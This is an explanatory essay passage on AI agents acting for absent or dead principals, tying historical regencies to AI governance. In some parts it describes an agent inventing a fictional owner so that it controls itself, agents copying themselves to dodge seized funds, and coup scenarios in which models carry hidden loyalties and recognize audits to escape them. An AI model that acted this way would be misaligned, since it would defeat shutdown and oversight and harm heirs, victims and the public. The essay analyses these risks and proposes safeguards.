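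Madison answered that the dead also leave improvements, which create a debt for the living people who benefit from them, according to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends a related idea from the conservative writer Edmund Burke, that society is a partnership of past, present and future people. Dees argues that the living should respect the legacy of the past and leave a decent world to those who come later.

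Mrs Hale's employees owe something to the woman who built the firm, but they aren't obliged to run it by her rules forever. Jefferson's practical point is stronger for software than for laws. A legislature at least knows which laws are in force, but Mrs Hale's heirs may not know that her AI agent exists, so their failure to stop it would not show that they approved.

### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

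Most AI agents stop when a bank blocks their credential or the provider closes the account. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that nobody can stop this way because they run on a blockchain, a record that thousands of independent computers maintain together. Such an agent can hold funds, earn money to pay for its computing, and keep its access keys in a sealed part of a processor where even its creator cannot read them. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can revive it by adding more, even decades later.

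Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose AI agents already hold their own funds, issue digital tokens to raise money, and create successors. If the owner of such a system died, it could keep running without a principal, so that nobody owned it, directed it or was responsible for it. Hu and Fangting call these agents "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. Nobody would correct them if their behavior drifted, and behavior that earned enough money to keep them running would tend to persist.

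Their paper is a work of speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore possible futures. It centers on a fictional technical standard dated February 20, 2035. They developed the standard as a contest between people writing the rules and attackers trying to defeat the rules, using language models to help play both sides.

The fictional standard lists three responses to an owner's death: terminating the AI agent, freeing it, or letting somebody inherit it. An agent on this kind of blockchain has no off switch, and nobody would be responsible for a freed agent. The standard therefore requires inheritance, and every AI agent must have a named heir and either a human owner or a community that governs it.

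When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the AI agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, the system holds a vote on a new owner among people whose identities it has verified. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a common fund, much as property without heirs can pass to the state.

The attackers in the exercise first target the proof of death. They can forge certificates, or bribe the people who confirm deaths, and take over the AI agents of someone who is still alive. They can also conceal a real death and keep the profits. Worst of all, they can kill the principal, because an automatic transfer on death rewards whoever arranges the death. Wills and life insurance create a similar motive, but courts can refuse to let a killer inherit. An automatic system that pays an anonymous heir has no such safeguard.

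Hu and Fangting's defenders respond by requiring several independent witnesses, who lose money if they lie, and by delaying each transfer so that a living owner can object. These measures resemble Mrs Hale's five witnesses and four-day objection period, which work in the story. But each one brings back the kind of institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the last stage, the AI agent invents a person to be its next owner. It buys identity credentials, hires people to take the biometric tests, and registers the fictional person. The records look perfect, although nobody can arrange a meeting with the new owner. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to the fictional person, which leaves the agent in control of itself.

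The exercise cannot show how likely any of this is, but it shows that a rule requiring a human owner is only as reliable as the check that the human exists. Hu and Fangting also leave open whether an heir may refuse an AI agent, and what would happen to an agent that nobody wanted. On an open blockchain the standard would be voluntary, so the most dangerous agents could ignore it. Outside companies could still refuse to deal with those agents, for example by freezing their funds.

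Mrs Hale doesn't face this version of the problem, because her AI agent depends on a bank and a provider that can each cut it off. She should keep it that way. A system that nobody could shut down would prevent courts and trustees from correcting mistakes, even though it might appeal to someone who feared that her heirs would ignore her wishes.

### Arresting the software

When an AI agent without a principal causes harm, its victims may have nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes making the agent itself answerable, as maritime law does with ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship and hear a claim against it directly. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victims.

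The equivalent for an AI agent would be an official registration required to do business. A court could cancel the registration, seize the agent's money, or order its software stopped. Companies that supply language models would check the register and refuse to serve any agent that had been removed from it. None of this requires deciding whether the software is conscious.

The comparison leaves out the owner's role in making ship arrest work. Owners want their ships back, so the threat of arrest gives them a reason to pay claims and hire careful crews. An AI agent without a principal has no owner to respond to the threat. The paper notes this difficulty and cites an argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that AI systems without property have nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein, like the AI Frontiers commentary, propose letting AI systems own something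 that a court could threaten to take.

That would work only if the AI agent acted to protect its property and could not hide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent holds $20,000 and a court has a 25 percent chance of catching it and seizing all of it. The expected penalty is $5,000, so an agent that only maximized its funds would still carry out a harmful scheme worth $6,000. If it could first move the money to a copy of itself, the expected penalty would be close to zero. The paper acknowledges the danger of copying and compares it to a company that dissolves to escape its debts and reopens under a new name.

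Arrest can stop a harmful system and, if there is money to seize, compensate victims, even if it deters nothing. The paper suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. Its precedent is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to use in business, which also capped the owner's liability. A deposit held by a bank would pay victims whether or not the risk of losing it affected the agent's behavior. The amount would have to reflect the harm the agent could do, since a $20,000 deposit would cover only 4 percent of a $500,000 loss.

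### Renewal by a living person

Jefferson's argument suggests a simpler rule, under which an AI agent's authority lapses unless a living person renews it. The rule works whether or not the agent fears punishment, and even if nobody hears about the death. To renew the authority, somebody has to look at the accounts and agree to continue. The daily credential that Mrs Hale's bank renews automatically would not satisfy the rule, because one computer can go on approving another indefinitely.

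The interval between renewals limits how much an unnoticed death can cost. Suppose Mrs Hale and Ruth die in the same accident and nobody tells the bank. With a yearly renewal, the AI agent could send the clinic up to 24 more payments, worth $60,000. With a renewal every 90 days, it could send about six, worth $15,000. Renewing more often is more work for Ruth, but she could do it when she sends the accounts to a reviewer each quarter, as she already does.

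Stopping an agent suddenly can also do harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an AI agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps doing useful work after its owner dies. It also warns that an agent embedded in payment systems or supply chains could become too important to stop abruptly. Such agents need time to finish existing work while their users look for a new owner. If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, even a useful one, that is a good reason to shut it down in an orderly way.

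Renewal could also become a formality, or an AI agent could invent the person who renews it, as in Hu and Fangting's last stage. Requiring the person to appear at a bank or a lawyer's office would make that harder. This requirement wouldn't control software running on a blockchain or a stolen computer, so arrest and refusals of service are still useful against agents that escape, but they are a poor substitute for renewal when an ordinary agent's owner has died.

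### The clinic and the firm

| Option | The clinic's gift | The printing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI agent | Payments end unless a will or trust provides for them | Its officers or the executor take over the bills |
| Transfer it to the executor | It can help pay whatever the will leaves the clinic | It can help order paper until the estate is settled |
| Create trusts | A trustee can pay for as long as the fund lasts, and a court can redirect the money | The employees can enforce a trust in their favor; a purpose trust lasts at most 21 years |
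| Leave it running | It gives away money that belongs to the heirs | It may place orders for a firm that someone has sold |
| Make it answerable itself | The heirs can recover only what it still holds | Unpaid suppliers have the same problem |
| Require renewal | Payments stop by the next deadline unless somebody with authority continues them | Its orders stop too, while the payroll service continues separately |

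Mrs Hale should have the AI agent stop when Ruth or the lawyer confirms her death, and put her longer-term wishes into a will and a charitable trust. The trust would pay for treatment for people who cannot afford it, starting with the clinic. The will could tell the executor to look for a buyer for the firm who will keep the staff, and to close it only if it can't cover its costs over a full year. That protects the employees better than an immediate sale would, and doesn't require anyone to keep the printing business running for 1,000 years.

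The executor can then decide whether the AI agent is still useful. If so, the bank should issue a new credential in the executor's name, with limits that fit the will instead of the old mandate. If not, the lawyer should save the agent's records for the heirs before the provider closes the account.

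## When the absent principal is a ruler

Suppose Mrs Hale had also been the elected treasurer of her county when she had her stroke. Ruth could keep running the printing firm under the power of attorney, because the firm belongs to Mrs Hale. But neither Ruth nor the AI agent could sign the county's checks, even if Mrs Hale had told the agent to in her mandate, because the treasurer's job does not belong to her.

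### Why the ruler's consent is not enough

An officeholder already acts for other people, so her position is closer to Ruth's than to an owner's. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that lawmakers hold "but a delegated power from the people", so they cannot pass it on to anyone else. Pitt relied on a similar idea in 1788, when he denied that the Prince of Wales had any right to the regency. A ruler's proxy, whether a person or an AI system, needs authority from a constitution, a statute or whoever chooses the officeholder.

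Officeholders delegate much of their work. In *Carltona* (1943), a company objected to the British government's requisition of its factory because an official had made the decision instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal held that officials may act in a minister's name, because no minister could decide everything in person and the minister still answers to Parliament. This reasoning might extend to software that processes pension claims while a minister answers for it, but it would fit badly if the minister were in a coma and nobody had taken over the post.

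Public office also changes what the proxy needs to find out. Only Mrs Hale could say what she wanted for her firm, so Ruth has to work out what her aunt would have chosen. When a president is in a coma, the voters, the legislature and the courts can still make decisions. Even a perfect prediction of what the president would have decided doesn't give anyone the authority to carry out that decision.

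### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century until 751. The king appointed a member of a powerful family as mayor of the palace to manage the royal household. During the later seventh century, the mayors took over most of the governing, and the kings were left with ceremonial duties.

One mayor, Grimoald, tried to take the throne too early. When King Sigebert III died in 656, Grimoald had the king's son shorn of the long hair that marked Merovingian royalty and sent him to a monastery in Ireland. Grimoald then made his own son king, but he and his son were both dead within about six years.

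His relatives moved more slowly. Pepin of Herstal defeated the rival western kingdom in 687 and took the title Duke of the Franks. When he died in 714, his young grandson became mayor and the boy's grandmother governed for him, so she was acting for someone who was himself acting for the king. Pepin's son Charles Martel then won control of the whole kingdom by force. After the king died in 737, Charles ruled for four years without appointing another. Charles's sons put Childeric III on the throne in 743, probably because rebels were questioning the sons' right to rule.

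Einhard writes in *The Life of Charlemagne* that by then the king had only his title, his hair and beard, and one country estate with a small income. He received ambassadors and gave them answers that the mayor had suggested or even imposed. Einhard served Charlemagne, the son of the mayor who deposed Childeric, so he had a motive to make the last Merovingians look useless.

That mayor, Pepin the Short, already had control and wanted legitimacy. According to the Frankish royal annals, he asked Pope Zachary whether it was good that the kings of the Franks had no power. The pope replied that it was better to call the man who had the power king. Pepin took the crown in 751, and Childeric went to a monastery. People who governed a country through an AI system for twenty years could make the same argument, especially if the system had done the job well.

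### The Hōjō regents

The Hōjō family ruled Japan for 130 years without taking the title of shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. Minamoto no Yoritomo became shogun in the 1190s and died in 1199. In 1203 his eldest son was deposed as shogun, exiled and then murdered, aged 21. Yoritomo's father-in-law, Hōjō Tokimasa, became regent for the second son, Sanetomo, who was about eleven.

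The regency therefore began with an ordinary justification, and it should have ended when Sanetomo grew up. But he never gained control, and his nephew murdered him in 1219. Sanetomo left no heir, so the Hōjō brought a small boy from an aristocratic family in Kyoto and made him shogun in 1226. In 1244, when he was a grown man, they replaced him with his young son. By choosing children, the regents made sure there was always a reason for a regency.

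The retired emperor Go-Toba went to war against the Hōjō regents in 1221 and lost, and they exiled him to a remote island. They kept both the imperial court and the shoguns afterwards, because orders had to be issued in those names to look lawful.

They also governed competently. The third regent, Yasutoki, appointed a cosigner for official orders, set up a council that gave possible rivals a share in decisions, and issued a written legal code in 1232. These reforms made the government better and the regency harder to remove.

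In time, power within the family also moved away from the person who formally held it. After 1256 the real ruler was the head of the Hōjō family, who was not always the regent. In 1311 the headship passed to a boy of about eight, and his relatives and a retainer made the decisions. The emperor's power had by then passed through the shogun, the regent and the head of the family to the people who decided for him. A ruler's AI agent that could create sub-agents might build an equally long chain of delegation within hours.

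### Evidence from larger numbers

Two famous usurpations cannot show how often proxies keep power, and the larger datasets mostly cover changes of ruler in general. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2020) combined records of civil wars with the fates of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. In case succession and war were linked only because rebels kill kings, they looked at successions after natural deaths, whose timing had nothing to do with politics. These successions still raised the risk of civil war substantially. The result supports settling in advance who takes over, but the study doesn't separate regencies from other successions.

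Manuel Eisner's *Killing Kings* covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800, according to the University of Cambridge. Fifteen percent were murdered, or about one for every 100 years of rule. At that rate, a monarch who reigned for twenty years would have had about an 18 percent chance of being murdered. The data exclude regents, though regents faced many of the same rivals.

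In imperial China, members of the court were far more likely than rebels to kill an emperor, and the risk was higher for emperors who relied on a regency of ministers when they came to the throne. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025) used original data on child emperors and their regents to study why some regencies were safer. A new emperor and the officials he inherits have reason to fear each other, since he may purge them and they may overthrow him. The study found that female regents could make the young emperor's position more stable, because custom protected them from purges and discouraged them from taking the throne.

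Custom did not always stop an emperor's widow from taking the throne for herself, as Wu Zetian did in 690. Dynasties also didn't assign regents at random, so courts where an emperor's mother could take charge may already have been calmer than the rest.

The danger to child rulers also changed over time. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* recounts that after the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers murdered two of his young sons to keep them from a share of power. By the eleventh century, youth was becoming a poor reason to pass over an heir. None of these figures gives the share of regents who refused to hand power back, which would be the most useful number here.

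### What stopped human proxies

The mayors and the Hōjō kept power across generations by making the job hereditary, but each death still gave other people an opening, as in 714. An AI system does not die, so it offers no such opening. Finnveden and colleagues argued that institutions run by AI could keep their aims far longer than any dynasty. The provider can replace the model, but the provider chooses when. A legislature would have to create an opening by setting an expiry date that the software could not extend.

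Rivals are a check only if they have comparable tools. If one company's AI system advised the cabinet, the army and the opposition, the company would know all their plans. Rival companies or governments with systems of their own could still resist.

An heir who grows up can also take power back. Edward III of England became king in 1327 at age 14, and his mother and her ally Roger Mortimer ruled for him. Three years later he and a few friends entered Nottingham Castle at night and seized Mortimer. A young ruler could still take power back from the people running an AI system in a similar way, but only with helpers who did not depend on the system. If it drafted his letters and arranged his meetings, its operators might learn of the plan before his friends did.

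The last restraint is that proxies need other people, who can refuse. In 1333 the Hōjō sent the general Ashikaga Takauji to crush a revolt. He changed sides, and the regency fell within weeks. (He later made himself shogun, so a refusal can also serve the person who refuses.)

AI could weaken this restraint more than any other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a plot needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If obedient AI systems replaced 18 of the officials, the chance would rise to 0.9², or 81 percent. Developers could train the systems to refuse, which would be a powerful check if it worked. But 18 copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, so a way round one refusal would probably work on them all.

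### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the possibility that humans could no longer block a coup by refusing to cooperate. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI systems could do that work, a small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power without them.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appeared to serve every customer while favoring one person. Because AI systems help build their successors, that loyalty could pass to later models. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons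 design, and use a temporary lead to make themselves impossible to remove.

The proposed safeguards address each of these. Developers would put rules against helping with coups in their models' specifications and government contracts, let independent teams test whether the models comply, and audit the models for hidden loyalties. They would also secure the models against tampering and give several independent bodies access to their best capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

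Personal loyalty also causes problems when the ruler is absent. An AI system loyal to one president would go on serving him after a stroke incapacitated him, or serve whoever held his credentials. A system loyal to the office would have to determine who held it, which could be in dispute for weeks under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. During the dispute, it should follow whatever the constitution and the courts provide, and its instructions have to include this rule before a president falls ill.

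Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way, so the analysis is an argument about the future. It also assumes that AI systems will do what their controllers want. A reader pointed out in a comment on *AI-enabled coups* that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because few humans would be left to keep it in check. An AI system with aims of its own could then take power for itself.

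The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a fictional scenario about hidden loyalty. It has four stated assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power.

In July 2027 the executive fears that the government will take over his company. He has private access to an AI system that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He persuades a few employees to give him the permissions he needs, on the pretext of hunting for spies. Copies of the system then secretly train the company's next model to serve him. The government sets up an oversight committee and removes his special access, but the committee relies on the model for advice. Rival companies audit the model and find nothing, because it recognizes their tests.

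By the end, the executive is a "shogun-like figure", while the president keeps the legal authority. Chinese diplomats negotiate with the executive first, and the two heads of state shake hands afterwards. The king Einhard describes received his ambassadors in much the same way.

The group's members gave guesses of 2 to 20 percent for the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over. They also point out a tension in their assumptions, because if nobody can check an AI system's goals, the executive cannot be sure that it is loyal to him either, which might put some people off trying. From outside, a coup by a loyal system would look the same as one by a system that was using him.

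They think a concerned government could prevent such a plot more easily than it could prevent misaligned AI. Their remedies include early transparency about what AI companies are doing, monitoring that covers every employee and that not even the chief executive can switch off, and an end to unlogged systems that obey any request.

### A minister, a voice and a signature

AI systems have so far done much less in public office than they do in these accounts. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a human still held the legal authority. Giving software the title of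 minister doesn't remove corruption if people can still set the tender rules.

In Pakistan, an AI system supplied only a voice. In December 2023, while former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party played a speech of about four minutes in a cloned version of his voice at an online rally. The party said that the text came from notes he had passed to his lawyers. After the February 2024 election, it released another AI-voiced speech claiming victory. Khan held no office by then, so the software exercised no public power. Childeric had spoken other people's words in his own voice. Khan's party said that the cloned voice was speaking Khan's own words, but listeners could not check that.

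The same problem of proof arose in the United States over a much simpler machine, the autopen, which reproduces a person's signature. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may not delegate the decision to sign a bill, but may tell an aide to affix his signature. Barack Obama signed a bill this way in 2011, when he was in France and a surveillance law was about to expire.

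In 2025 Donald Trump declared that pardons Joe Biden had issued by autopen were void and alleged that aides had acted without Biden's knowledge. Biden answered that he had made the decisions himself. He told *The New York Times* that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria rather than every name. In October, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee reported that the records did not adequately show his approval. Democrats replied that his former aides had testified he was in charge.

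A president can reasonably give a standing instruction by approving criteria for other people to apply. The signing machine hardly matters to the dispute, because a handwritten signature would not show what he had understood either. It would help to have a record from the time of what his staff asked him, who was present and what he answered.

An AI agent would make such a record easier to produce and to fake. A system that had learned a president's style could write the order, the memo recording his approval and the later statement defending it. So at least one person who does not run the software should hear the president decide and keep a separate note.

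### The argument of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry think that AI should eventually make some important decisions, a position nobody took in the autopen dispute. The disagreement within the industry became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more capable than people. They compare this to driving, which they think people ought to do less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

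Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

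Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said it is extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete tasks such as driving a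 car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is a good one and matches the difference between a minister and the minister's officials in *Carltona*, but it is hard to apply to some of the cases. Distributing an economy's resources is governing, even if software does it one payment at a time. Safety-critical decisions include both braking a car, which is a task, and ordering a city to evacuate, which is governing.

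The driving comparison shows only that AI may be more competent. A driver who lets AI drive is usually giving up her own decision, while a president who lets AI decide is giving up one that belongs to the public. Castro also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics. If that happened, a legislature could keep every legal power to overrule an AI system but not know when to use it.

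### A caretaker with a short term

The best case for an AI caretaker is that it would have no ambitions of its own, no children to enrich and no claim to the throne. In this it would be somewhat like the female regents who steadied Chinese courts. It would know the files, work through the night and treat ministers' relatives like anyone else. The treasury could also limit the AI's payments more strictly than a regent's influence.

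Some of these advantages are smaller than they look, because human offices already provide a good deal of continuity. *Mapping Diplomatic Representation in Europe, 1648-1715* (2026) compared how often diplomatic missions ended around 63 changes of ruler between 1651 and 1712 with how often they ended in ordinary years. A new ruler affected who held the posts, but had no detectable effect on which states the country dealt with. In 2010 and 2011 Belgium went 541 days without a new government after an election, while the outgoing ministers and the civil service carried on.

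The people behind the software can be ambitious even though the software is not. A company that supplied the caretaker would have an interest in tax law and in who regulated AI, and a palace aide with the password could gain the kind of power the Frankish mayors of the palace held. Their ambition might be hidden, whereas everyone at court can see a regent's.

A caretaker AI is therefore defensible only for routine acts, for a short time, and under a human deputy who is accountable for it. The following division is an example.

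| Business during the absence | What the AI system may do | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, pensions and existing contracts | Pay them at the amounts already set | The human deputy, if someone disputes a payment |
| Permits about to expire | Extend them on the same terms until the absence ends | The responsible official |
| Appointments and dismissals | Prepare files | The deputy or the legislature |
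| New laws, pardons and prosecutions | Nothing beyond finding documents | Whoever the constitution names |
| Military orders | Nothing | The lawful acting commander |
| Its own term, permissions and software | Nothing | The legislature |

The term could be 30 days, with one extension if the legislature voted for it. After 60 days a human successor would have to take over the whole job. A short term matters more if the system works well, because people would soon prefer keeping it to arguing about who should govern, much as the Hōjō regency lasted partly because it was useful.

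The power to revoke should belong to a body that the ruler does not control. If only the ruler could stop the caretaker, aides could claim that he wanted it to continue, much as Wilson's circle spoke for him in 1919. If only the provider could stop it, that company could threaten to halt the government. A third of the legislature might be enough to suspend the caretaker, so that the ruler's own party could not keep it running alone, while extending its term would take a majority. A court could also end its authority, and the treasury would then refuse its credentials whatever the software did.

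Under these limits, the caretaker could do little in a crisis. If a river flooded on the twelfth day, it could release money already budgeted for emergencies and phone the deputy, but it could not order anyone to leave home. Somebody with that authority therefore has to be on call for all 30 days.
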